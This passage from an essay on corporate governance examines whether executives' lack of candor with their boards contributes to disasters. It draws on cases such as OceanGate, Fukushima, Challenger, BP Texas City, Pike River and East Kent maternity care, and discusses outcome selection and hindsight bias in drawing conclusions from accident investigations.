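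There was also a warning of trouble with the second hull in July 2022, when people on board heard a loud bang as the Titan neared the surface after its 80th dive. Sensors recorded a clear change in how the hull behaved under pressure on later dives. OceanGate never properly analyzed the data, and it stored the submersible outdoors for much of the Canadian winter. By the 2023 season, the company had no director of engineering. The investigators concluded that Rush had left the post vacant to keep the expedition on course, which removed a person who might have blocked the dives or raised concerns with the board.

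OceanGate had six directors who met regularly, and Rush largely controlled what they heard. One of them, a retired Coast Guard admiral, told the investigators that Rush spent most of the meetings explaining what the company was going to do. He could not recall hearing any director object or receiving the company's bylaws. OceanGate had advertised his regulatory expertise, but he said he had repeatedly told Rush he had none. The investigators judged that the board served mainly to lend the company credibility and that Rush had deliberately sidelined it.

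Some directors may nevertheless have known a good deal about the hulls. The fired director of engineering said that, according to Rush, two directors had complained that the company should have known the first hull was compromised. This account is second-hand, and Rush could not confirm or deny it. If it is true, at least two directors knew that one carbon fiber hull had failed before the company took paying customers down in another. A former director of engineering also told investigators that one board member had been responsible for the hull-monitoring system's hardware.

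The U.S. Coast Guard documented several ways Rush misled people outside his board. He inflated the second hull's record by counting 49 dives made with the first. To get a captain's license, he submitted a letter that gave the Titan's size as 26 tons, though the Coast Guard later estimated it at four. These deceptions do not prove that he lied to his directors.

Rush probably believed the Titan was safe, since he kept diving in it himself. But he was still obliged to tell the board that two of his senior specialists had opposed his plans, and that the second hull had made a loud noise and then behaved differently.

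An informed board could have prevented these deaths by canceling the 2023 dives. It had 11 months after the bang to order an independent inspection, and the company's bylaws gave it authority over the business. The first director of engineering had already helped stop the 2019 expedition by refusing to sign.

Even with all the facts, OceanGate's board would have needed unusual courage to cancel the season, because Rush had so much power over the company. He was its founder, chief pilot and main investor, and the board had never openly disagreed with him. He also lent the company $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023, when it was so short of money that it asked employees to go without pay for a time. Canceling the season might have bankrupted it.

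### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. In 2002 a government research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off that coast. TEPCO's engineers used this assessment when they reviewed the plant's defenses, and in March 2008 a subsidiary gave them a worst-case estimate of 15.7 meters for the tsunami's height. The main reactor buildings stood on ground about 10 meters above sea level.

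In June 2008, engineers at TEPCO took an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the Fukushima Daiichi plant to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive who joined the board that month. At the end of July, he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the estimate's method, and put off building new defenses. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, who was also a director, learned of the estimate later that year. At a meeting in February 2009 attended by TEPCO's chairman and president, a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 meters was possible. The company did not give the regulator the 15.7-meter estimate until March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors.

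Some directors did hear the bad news. The engineers told Muto, the responsible executive and a board member, and the company's two most senior leaders heard at least a vague version. There is little sign that anyone asked the full board to make a decision about the estimate, so other directors may have known nothing. But the central dispute is whether Muto's response was reasonable, and more candor from his engineers would not have settled it.

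Japanese courts have disagreed about that, and about whether acting on the estimate would have averted the accident:

- In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman of criminal negligence over the deaths of 44 patients during the evacuation. It was not persuaded that the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to oblige them to stop the plant. Higher courts upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro, the Supreme Court doing so in March 2025. The former chairman had died by then.
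- In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected evacuees' claims against the government. The majority reasoned that a seawall designed around the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out, because the real earthquake was much larger and the tsunami came from a wider front. One judge dissented, arguing that waterproofing could have protected the plant.
- A month later, in a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. It found the 2002 assessment credible and concluded that making key buildings and rooms watertight would probably have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court reversed this judgment in June 2025, holding that the executives did not have enough reason to foresee such a tsunami.

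Courts disagreed about whether the disaster could have been prevented largely because they considered different remedies. Seawalls work only if they are high enough and in the right places, whereas watertight doors and backup generators on higher ground would have helped against many different tsunamis. A board that took the estimate seriously might have chosen either approach. Closing the plant in 2008 would have been the surest protection, but it would have meant giving up a large source of electricity because of a forecast that experts disputed.

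In 2002 the authorities revealed that TEPCO had deceived its regulator by falsifying inspection records in the 1980s and 1990s, in some cases to hide cracks in reactor parts. Its chairman and president resigned, and by the following spring the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks. In 2007 it admitted to more falsified data. Someone who treated dishonesty as a warning sign would have been right to worry about TEPCO long before the tsunami. But the falsified records concerned other equipment, and the cracks did not cause the meltdowns.

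### Deceit, omission and boards that did not ask

The table separates what executives did from what their boards had failed to do, since both can leave directors ignorant.

| | Executives' conduct toward directors | The board's own failure | Could an informed board have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Alleged false assurances and selective disclosure | Had no regular reports on airplane safety; postponed its own investigation | Yes, for the second crash, by securing a grounding |
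| Blue Bell | Alleged omission of test results; intent unclear | Had no regular reports on food safety | Probably, if it had acted early and at every affected plant |
| OceanGate | Control of information, according to investigators; no specific lie to directors established | Accepted Rush's plans without recorded dissent | Yes, by canceling the dives |
| TEPCO | Estimate reached some directors; little sign that it went to the full board | Did not press for interim defenses | Disputed |

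The evidence of deceit is clearest at OceanGate and TEPCO, but they are known to have deceived mainly customers and regulators. Boeing's shareholders alleged that Muilenburg misled the directors, but the settlement left that allegation untested. Blue Bell's executives seem to have failed to tell the board about the danger rather than lied about it. None of the four cases produced a trial finding that an executive caused the deaths by knowingly lying to the board.

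The American boards had also made it easy for executives to say nothing. Directors who had never heard of MCAS or the listeria tests could still have required a report on product safety at every meeting. To stay silent, an executive would then have had to leave bad news out of a document meant to contain it, which is riskier than never raising the subject. Several US airlines already had board safety committees, but Boeing did not.

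An informed board might have saved lives, but these failures make it hard to credit candor alone. Boards that had not asked about safety were probably also slower to act on it, as Boeing's and Blue Bell's responses suggest. Of the four cases, Boeing is the strongest evidence that candor could have mattered, because its directors lacked a specific, alarming estimate while there was still time to use it. TEPCO is the weakest, because a director had the crucial number for more than two years and chose to have it studied.

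## Disasters in which warnings were lost without a lie, or heard and ignored

Some warnings never reach the people who could act on them, even though nobody lied, and others are heard but change nothing. If most disasters happen in these ways, more candor from leaders would seldom prevent them, and replacing an evasive chief executive with an honest one may not make a company safer. This is the strongest alternative to the idea that dishonest leaders cause accidents, and its best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

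### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right booster rocket after the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, failed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, took testimony from the people who had argued about those seals the night before the launch.

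NASA, a government agency, had no corporate board. The officials whose role came closest to a board's were Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program. Below them, the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in Utah. Unlike outside directors, Moore and Aldrich worked on the shuttle full time and met about the Challenger launch every day. On the afternoon of January 27, with an overnight forecast in the low twenties Fahrenheit, their management team asked its members to call if any problem came up. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, was at that meeting.

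At about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's engineers met in Utah and agreed that the forecast temperature was far outside their experience. They feared that cold, stiff O-rings would be too slow to seal the joint at ignition. They explained this to Marshall in a conference call at 5:45. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood that they wanted a delay, and he advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz had heard only questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to tell Aldrich.

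A larger call began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's booster manager, Joseph Kilminster, said he could not recommend a launch.

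Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, one of the engineers, sketched the joint again for the managers, and his colleague Roger Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot from an earlier cold flight. Both men stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, then said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided in favor of launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of it.

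At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line did. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept urging Reinartz and Mulloy in person to delay the launch. Around 11:30 Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to tell him that rough seas were driving back the ships meant to recover the used boosters, and that NASA might lose some parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings, and Aldrich decided to go ahead with the launch.

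| Official | Position | What he had heard about the seals by launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Marshall's managers for the boosters and shuttle projects | Thiokol's objection, its reversal and McDonald's continued protests |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the chain that approved launches | Some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, but the issue was resolved |
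| Aldrich | Shuttle program manager | Nothing about the objection |
| Moore | Head of space flight | Nothing about the objection |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about the objection |

The Rogers Commission judged it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would have waited for 53°F. The claim is credible, even though it was made after the disaster, since NASA routinely postponed launches and had postponed this one the day before because of wind. Aldrich needed only to wait for a warmer day, whereas Boeing's directors would have had to press to ground a whole fleet.

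It is less clear how much Aldrich would have had to hear to act. Lucas learned at about 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and then withdrawn its objection, and he saw a copy of Kilminster's signed recommendation, but he did nothing. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. A short, accurate call telling Aldrich that a concern had been raised and resolved might therefore have changed nothing either.

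Knowing that Thiokol's engineers still disagreed with their own managers would have swayed Lucas, but the managers, who knew this, did not pass it on. Mulloy said he did not know what happened during the half hour when Thiokol was off the line, though McDonald's protests gave him reason to wonder. Even if everything Kilminster sent to NASA about the company's final position was true, it would have left the wrong impression. This looks like selective disclosure, although the managers may have thought that a customer needed only the company's recommendation.

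### Vaughan and the normalization of deviance

The Rogers Commission blamed people as well as procedures. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's case was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

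After ten years studying the records, Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the people who managed the boosters had come to regard damaged O-rings as normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance. She rejected the popular version of the story, in which managers under budget and schedule pressure knowingly overrode the engineers.

After a flight, engineers would find damage, work out its cause and make a repair. Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’*, describes how they added heat-resistant putty to protect the seals. The repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA gradually came to treat scorched seals as an acceptable risk. Vaughan also found structural secrecy, because knowledge was scattered across separate parts of the organization.

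Much of the Rogers Commission's own evidence fits her account. NASA had known since December 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup and that a joint failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 Marshall formally restricted launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the restriction or the waivers. But no rule required every level of management to consider waivers. Mulloy's project did not class the damage as an anomaly, so the project did not produce the reports required for anomalies. The Commission accepted that neither Mulloy's level of management nor Thiokol's managers seemed to think the risk was critical.

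The engineers' data were also limited. The worst leakage of soot past a seal had occurred on the 53°F flight, but some had occurred on a flight at 75°F. When listeners asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he could not. Lund later said that the burden of proof had reversed that evening. Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but now it was trying to prove that they would fail.

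Defenders of the Commission's harsher view can point out that several people did not find the risk normal that night. Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and Lovingood wanted Aldrich told. Reinartz admitted that he himself decided not to tell Aldrich. After more than two hours of argument about a part that could destroy the shuttle, Mulloy called Aldrich about parachutes and did not mention the argument. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, told Mulloy that a person who had spent two hours debating whether an airliner's wing would fall off would at least mention it to the pilot.

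Mulloy's answer supports Vaughan more than it first appears to. NASA's written launch criteria required managers to discuss bad weather where the boosters would land, but did not cover the temperature of the joints. Mulloy therefore saw the O-rings as a matter for his own level of management, which had settled it. A manager who was consciously hiding a danger might have given the same answer, though, and nothing in the testimony rules that out.

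The dispute over Mulloy's motive matters less under the definition of candor used for boards. He was not candid with Aldrich, even if he sincerely thought the launch was safe, because he knew a material fact, had attended a meeting where such facts were requested, and did not tell Aldrich when they spoke by telephone. But if Vaughan is right, a more honest man with the same training, rules and experience would probably not have saved the crew.

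Before Vaughan's book, the usual explanation was groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to value harmony over doubt. According to Astronomy magazine, social scientists saw signs of it in NASA's overconfidence and in the way its staff treated engineers from an outside firm. Groupthink might explain the silence when Reinartz asked for dissent, but it fits the preceding hours badly, because Boisjoly and Thompson had argued until their managers stopped listening.

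In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. The publisher of the later edition of Vaughan's book attributes that loss to a similar decision-making process. A recurrence 17 years later is some evidence that the problem lay more in the organization than in a few managers of the 1980s, though two accidents at one agency cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Texas City's falling injury rates

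Falling injury rates reassured BP's leaders before the 2005 explosion at Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the Baker panel credited BP with significant improvements.

Accurate injury figures can mislead a board. Suppose 2,000 people work full time at a refinery and suffer 40 recordable injuries in a year, a rate of 2.0 per 200,000 hours worked. Better gloves and handrails cut the injuries to 20 and the rate to 1.0. If one of those 20 injuries is a death, it accounts for only 0.05 of the rate, and a corroded pipe adds nothing until it bursts. The plant manager can report the rate honestly, and the chief executive can repeat it accurately to the board, without the board learning that the pipe is getting thinner.

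Investigators disagreed about the role of cost-cutting. CNN Money's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the Baker panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money. The CSB attributed the disaster to "drastic cost-cutting" at the refinery. Both could be right, because an executive who orders a budget cut may expect managers to find waste. If injuries keep falling afterwards, he will conclude that the cut did no harm, even when it has damaged safety in ways the injury rate doesn't measure.

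BP had chosen the panel's members and paid for its work, which might make its gentler finding suspect. But the CSB had called for the panel, and *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* praised its work as thorough and independent. The panel was also reviewing BP's oversight of its refineries in general, rather than what had caused the disaster at one of them.

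More honesty about injuries would have changed nothing at Texas City. More honesty about the equipment might have helped, since people at the refinery knew that much of it was in disrepair, but someone would first have had to see that directors needed to know this. The CSB seems to have thought the problem reached the top. It addressed its request for a panel to BP's global board, and Merritt (2005) explained in *Statement of CSB Chairman Carolyn W. Merritt* that this was the first urgent recommendation in the agency's eight-year history.

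According to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*, the panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor to report to it every year for at least five years, and that the board publish its own annual account of the company's process safety. Directors would need these measures even if nobody had misled them, because honest managers still report only what the company has chosen to measure.

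### Pike River's directors wait to be told

Five years after Texas City, the directors of Pike River, a new underground coal mine on New Zealand's South Island, were reading much the same figures. On November 19, 2010, methane in the mine exploded and killed 29 men. Two others escaped. The Pike River Royal Commission found in its *Commission's Report* that the company had started producing coal before it had finished the systems needed to do so safely.

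Methane is explosive when it makes up 5 to 15 percent of the air. In the last 48 days before the disaster, workers and supervisors reported methane at explosive levels 21 times and at lower but potentially dangerous levels 27 times. The last reports came on the morning of the explosion.

The directors apparently knew nothing of these reports. According to the Pike River Royal Commission's *What happened at Pike River*, the safety statistics in their monthly papers were mainly injury rates and time lost to accidents. They seem to have received nothing that showed whether the ventilation and gas monitoring worked. The board's health, safety and environment committee was meant to hold a meeting twice a year. When the mine exploded, its last one was 13 months in the past, and it had none scheduled for 2011. John Dow, who chaired both the committee and the board, explained the lapse by saying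 that the whole board had been taking more interest in safety.

Dow thought managers had plenty of chances to bring him their worries, including at company dinners and barbecues. He compared the division between directors and managers to that between church and state. The Pike River Royal Commission rejected the comparison and said his attitude was that things were under control "unless told otherwise."

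Dow could have learned a good deal from outsiders' written reports, without relying on anyone's candor. In 2009 a professional colleague told him of concerns about training and culture at the mine. Dow discussed them with a mining consultant, David Stewart, and referred him to the general manager. Stewart visited eight times in early 2010 and reported, among other problems, that the mine had no remote gas monitoring connected to its control room and that its ventilation structures were inadequate. Dow never asked for Stewart's reports. In July 2010 a firm working for the mine's insurers surveyed the mine, rated a methane explosion as "possible" and repeated its 2009 advice that the company assess its main hazards. Dow knew of the survey but had not read it, and nobody had briefed the board on it.

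Managers bore some of the blame. On November 15, four days before the explosion, the board questioned Douglas White, the new general manager, about safety. Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster* reports that he called methane more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem. Over five days the previous month, methane had passed 5 percent six times.

White misled the directors if he had that record in mind when he spoke, but he may have believed what he told them. The Pike River Royal Commission found that nobody had gathered and analyzed the incident reports for senior managers, so he could have known about particular readings without seeing how often they occurred. A manager who plays down a danger can sound the same as one whose company has never added up the warnings.

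Dow's testimony is mixed evidence on whether more candor would have helped. Barrett, in *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures*, reported that Dow was horrified by some of the evidence and conceded that the reporting system had failed, since the board had not known how often methane passed 5 percent. But the Royal Commission recorded that Dow was comfortable with the reporting and regarded individual incidents as matters for managers on site. If he did see incidents that way, more candid managers might have accomplished little, because he would have handed the problem back to them.

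Stopping work would also have hurt the company financially. It had once predicted more than a million tonnes of coal a year by 2008, but it had shipped only 42,000 tonnes in total. It was borrowing to stay open, and this was its only mine. The Pike River Royal Commission thought mining should have stopped until the company could manage the risks. New Zealand's Department of Labour, which faced no such losses, had ample evidence that the mine was breaking the law and let it continue. So it is far from certain that the directors would have closed the mine if they had seen every methane report, though their oversight left managers with no need to lie to keep it open.

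### East Kent's board hears and resists

Directors of East Kent Hospitals, a trust that runs public hospitals in southeast England, had been warned about its maternity care. Kirkup (2022) investigated the care that two of the trust's hospitals provided between 2009 and 2020 in *Reading the signals*. His panel assessed 202 cases and judged that care of the nationally recognized standard could have changed the outcome in 97 of them, including 45 of 65 baby deaths. The families had volunteered, so these proportions do not apply to all births at the hospitals, but Kirkup regarded the numbers as a minimum.

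Poor maternity care harms one family at a time, so a ward's leaders get many more chances to learn than the owner of a mine. Kirkup counted eight opportunities that the East Kent trust missed. The first came in 2010, when the medical director told the board of a rise in babies with a kind of brain damage caused by lack of oxygen. The trust reviewed 91 unexplained admissions to its special care units and found substandard care in 40 percent of them.

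An outside director raised this figure at a board meeting. The medical director replied that it was 1.9 percent of total births and that the trust had not stood out in national statistics. Most births go well even where care is poor, so a comparison with all births makes almost any failure look small. Kirkup found no evidence that anyone followed up the review's recommendations on clinical practice.

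The trust openly resisted later warnings. In 2014 the Care Quality Commission, England's health care inspectorate, rated it "Inadequate." The trust quibbled for six months and sent back hundreds of minor objections, some about grammar and spelling. A former board member told Kirkup's panel that the trust had decided to "fight the regulators." In 2016 the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists reported that some senior doctors refused to come in when they were on call at night. Some senior obstetricians dismissed the college's review as rubbish, and the trust did not share it with the commission. The trust put maternity on its register of extreme risks that June, then removed it in 2019, when it had completed fewer than a quarter of the planned actions.

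A new head of midwifery, alarmed by accounts of bullying, began an inquiry in 2014. Just over half of the 110 staff interviewed described unsupportive behavior. She told the chief nurse and others that the unit at one hospital was unsafe and should close. When she and the personnel department moved against some senior midwives, 49 people signed a grievance, the trust withdrew its support from her, and she resigned. When she asked her professional body about going public, it advised her not to because of the risk to her career. The Royal College's reviewers found that by 2016 midwives and junior doctors had given up reporting unacceptable conduct because nothing ever came of it.

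At East Kent, the leadership's own conduct made the people below less candid, which recalls Westrum's messengers. But the harm did not depend on everyone falling silent. Inspectors and reviewers who had nothing to fear from the trust kept reporting bad news, and the board still did not act on it effectively.

Some of the warnings did lose force before they reached the board. Kirkup describes how staff at each level summarized problems for the next until their importance was no longer obvious, and health service officials told his panel that the board did not seem fully aware of the concerns about maternity care. He nevertheless held successive boards, chairs and chief executives accountable, because they had the information that there were serious failings and were in a position to act. These findings are compatible, since the directors may have missed the details of particular failures while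 knowing enough, by 2014 at the latest, to demand them. East Kent Hospitals' *Reading the signals one year on* (2023) records the board's apology for failing to act effectively.

Deceit is hard to identify in this record. When a baby named Harry Richford died in 2017, seven days after a badly managed delivery, the trust classified his death as "expected" because he had reached intensive care with severe brain damage, and at first refused to refer the case to the coroner. In many other cases, people at the trust left key details out of the accounts they gave to families and official bodies. Kirkup found no conscious conspiracy, although the effect was to cover up the truth. A manager who omits a damaging fact out of habit is not being candid, even if there is no conspiracy.

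East Kent also offers some slight evidence that evasiveness can be a warning sign. In 2018 a new national body investigating harm in maternity care found that East Kent had an unusually high rate of serious incidents. It also struggled to get information and interviews from the trust, whereas other trusts in the region generally welcomed its help. Local health officials had complained of the same defensiveness as early as 2013. Anyone who judged the hospitals by how their leaders treated awkward questions would have been right to worry years before Harry Richford was born. However, the incidents may have caused the defensiveness, rather than the other way around.

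East Kent went through several chief executives during these years without solving the problem. Kirkup observed that each change encouraged the belief that this time things would get better, but his panel detected no improvement between 2009 and 2020 in the cases it assessed.

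## What accident cases can and cannot prove

Investigators examined the boards of BP, Boeing, Pike River and East Kent because people had died. Organizations that have had no disaster rarely face such scrutiny, so nobody knows how often their executives withhold information from directors. Without that figure, no number of accident reports, however good, can establish that a lack of candor makes disasters more likely.

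### The British review of ten disasters

In 2023, HSE reviewed research for Britain's nuclear regulator on whether good corporate governance contributes to good safety. Of the seven papers it kept, two discussed recommendations that followed BP's accidents, and one described an energy company's process safety audits but did not evaluate whether they worked. Another reported interviews with 34 board members at 13 Swedish companies about how they oversaw health and safety, but did not look at safety results. A 2013 review of hospital boards came closest to an answer, finding some evidence that the boards of high-performing hospitals gave priority to patient safety and set measurable goals. Most of the studies it covered looked at American hospitals at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether attentive boards improve hospitals or good hospitals attract attentive directors.

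Identifying organizations with good safety looked too difficult in the time available, but reports on disasters were public, so HSE instead asked what boards could learn from disasters. HSE and the regulator chose ten disasters, partly because each had left enough documents to study. They included Boeing's crashes, Texas City, Fukushima, Challenger, East Kent and the 2019 collapse of a mining dam at Brumadinho in Brazil, which killed 270 people. HSE compared each case with the Wates Principles, a British code of good governance for large private companies.

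Eight themes emerged: organizational silos, poor understanding of risk, conflicts of interest, refusal to learn, boardroom biases such as groupthink, a "demand for positivity," toxic cultures that build up slowly, and a lack of accountability. The demand for positivity bears most directly on candor. Most of these boards never said outright that they wanted only good news, so they could deny it later. At East Kent, criticism left board members "angry and hurt." At Brumadinho, contractors may have felt pressure to write the safety documents that managers wanted to see. If this demand for positivity is common, some boards are partly responsible for their executives' evasiveness.

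HSE concluded that it is not yet clear whether good governance leads to good safety, but that poor governance appears to contribute to poor safety. HSE also cautioned that other organizations may share the faults it found. This weakens the second conclusion, because faults that are just as common in safe organizations cannot by themselves explain why these ten had disasters. HSE's researchers felt that ten cases were enough, since no new themes were appearing. More disaster cases would have added little, but the researchers did need organizations that had not had a disaster for comparison.

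Shaw, who works for the nuclear regulator, repeats HSE's finding in a conference paper and adds the personal opinion that good governance still has a key role in safety. That may well be right, but the review contains little evidence for it.

### Selecting on the outcome

Researchers who study only disasters are selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the result they want to explain. *The perils of outcome-based analysis* (2024), an essay on incident reviews, illustrates the error with American road deaths. Drunk drivers are involved in 32 percent of fatal crashes, and the other 68 percent involve only sober drivers. Someone who looked only at fatal crashes might conclude that sober driving is twice as dangerous, because they would miss all the drivers who got home safely, far more of whom were sober than drunk.

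Suppose that 20 of 1,000 hazardous organizations have a disaster, and that executives at 14 of those 20 had hidden serious dangers from their directors. To tell whether hiding dangers predicts disaster, we would also need to know how many of the other 980 organizations had executives who did the same.

| Share of the 980 disaster-free organizations whose executives also withheld | Disasters where executives withheld | Disasters where executives were candid |
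|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 of 308 (4.5%) | 6 of 692 (0.9%) |
| 70% | 14 of 700 (2%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| 90% | 14 of 896 (1.6%) | 6 of 104 (5.8%) |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that executives withheld warnings from their boards in 14 of 20 organizations that had disasters. If executives also withheld warnings in 30 percent of the organizations that had no disaster, organizations with secretive executives are about five times as likely to have one. If 70 percent did, candor makes no difference to the risk, and if 90 percent did, which is hard to believe, the candid organizations are more dangerous. An investigator who read all 20 accident reports could not tell which percentage was true, because the reports would contain the same 14 accounts of withheld warnings in each case.

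Even in the first row, 294 of the 308 organizations with secretive executives had no disaster, so an insurer who treated secrecy as a warning sign would mostly get false alarms. The fivefold difference also would not prove that secrecy caused the disasters, because financial pressure might have caused both.

BP's five American refineries provide a small, real comparison. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (the Baker panel) found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five, not only at Texas City. The panel also wrote that it was "under no illusion" that such deficiencies were limited to BP. Anyone who had read only about Texas City might have assumed that its faults set it apart. However, five refineries are a tiny sample, and Texas City may have been in worse shape than the rest.

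### Hindsight

*What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) describes a similar problem in court. A company can take enough precautions or too few, and harm can follow or not. A jury in an accident trial sees only one of these four combinations, in which the company took too few precautions and someone was harmed.

They also tested how much knowing about an accident sways people. They gave 277 mock jurors and 95 state judges an account of a railroad that federal officials had ordered to stop running trains until it improved a stretch of track. Some participants decided whether to lift the order. Others learned that the trains had kept running legally and that an accident had polluted a river, and decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages. Among the mock jurors, 33 percent of those who were not told of an accident decided against the railroad, compared with 67 percent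 of those who were. The difference among the judges was much smaller, 15 percent compared with 25 percent, and could be due to chance.

The verdicts are not strictly comparable, because keeping a safety order in place is a different decision from punishing a company. Exxon also helped pay for the research and, as a large oil company, has an interest in showing that juries punish too readily. The risk estimates are stronger evidence. Hastie and Viscusi asked everyone to judge the danger as it stood before any accident, yet both jurors and judges put the probability of a serious accident almost twice as high when they knew one had occurred.

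By law, courts in many countries may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. But *Hindsight bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, reports that knowing the outcome routinely affects these judgments.

Hindsight is especially troublesome when judging candor, because an executive who withholds a fact lacks candor only if the fact was material. Suppose a chief executive hears of 40 possible hazards in a year and tells her board about the ten that look worst. One of the other 30 then kills somebody. Investigators who know this will think any director would have wanted to see the memo about that hazard, and that she was right to leave out the 29 about hazards that came to nothing.

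Investigators can partly correct for hindsight by relying on judgments that people wrote down before the accident. The FAA's estimate of the 737 MAX's crash risk is strong evidence because the agency made it before the second crash, and it was already alarming then.

### What investigators and lawyers look for

Investigators can report only on what their instructions allow them to examine. According to the official commentary on Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005*, inquiries under the act have no power to determine civil or criminal liability. They establish facts and recommend ways to prevent a recurrence, so an inquiry can trace how a warning got lost but cannot rule on whether anyone broke the law by withholding it. Agencies can also widen their investigations over time. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated Texas City, it examined a company's safety culture for the first time in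 its nine-year history. If its earlier reports contain little about executives' attitudes, a researcher cannot conclude that those attitudes played no part in the accidents.

Investigators' assumptions also affect their findings. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) studied eight investigation manuals and concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the manual's theory of how accidents happen. *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators* (MacLean and Dror, 2023) found that professional investigators were more inclined than students to blame a person rather than the situation, yet were confident that they were objective. Such assumptions could make a count of dishonest executives too low, if investigators blame the operator at the controls and never examine what executives told the board, or too high, if they suspect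 the chief executive and mistake structural secrecy for a lie.

Lawsuits have a more predictable slant, because shareholders must allege particular failings to win. In the United States, they often sue a company's directors for failing to oversee it. Shapira (2025), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, writes that every major corporate fiasco now leads to such a suit. Shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which courts infer from the directors' actions because directors rarely put it in writing. In *A New Caremark Era* (2021), Shapira describes how shareholders use internal company records to argue that a board never discussed a critical problem, or that it knew about the problem and ignored it. They have little evidence to use against a board that heard a warning, responded sensibly and was unlucky, so such boards are probably scarce in court records.

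After a disaster, investors can also sue for securities fraud, usually alleging that the company hid or misstated the risk before its share price fell (Langevoort, *Disasters and Disclosures*, 2019). Only people who bought shares after the deception began can recover money, so their lawyers look for misleading statements as far back as possible. Judges do not always agree on what counts as misleading. After the Fundão mining dam collapsed in Brazil in 2015, investors sued both of its owners, Vale and BHP Billiton, over similarly vague promises about safety. One judge dismissed Vale's promises as puffery, while another thought BHP's could have misled investors.

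A lawsuit may not add independent evidence to an official investigation either. Strauss examined nearly 500 securities class actions from 2010 to 2015 in *Is Everything Securities Fraud?* (2021). In 16.5 percent, the most direct victims of the misconduct were not shareholders, as when a company sells contaminated drugs. Shareholders in these cases almost always benefited from a government investigation that had already uncovered the facts. A researcher who found the same concealment in an official report and a lawsuit might therefore be counting it twice. These suits settled for more than double the usual amount, but Strauss warns against treating this as proof of merit, since companies face intense pressure to settle.

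### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case can disprove a universal claim. Pike River, for example, disproves the claim that directors stay ignorant of a danger only when executives lie to them, because its chairman never asked for the reports that described the danger.

Cases can also establish who knew what, and when. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that in 2002 a new manager at Texas City judged the equipment "in complete decline," and that a follow-up study raised serious concerns about a major accident. The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 warned that somebody might die there within a year or 18 months. BP shared the audits and studies it commissioned from 2002 onward with executives in London and at least one member of the executive board. These documents do not, however, show what the outside directors knew.

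With enough documents, investigators can follow a warning from person to person and see where it stopped. In the Challenger case, they could identify the telephone call in which Mulloy and Reinartz told Aldrich about the parachutes but did not mention the O-rings. A statistical study of a thousand companies might show that secretive ones have more accidents, but it could not show how withholding a warning led to a particular launch.

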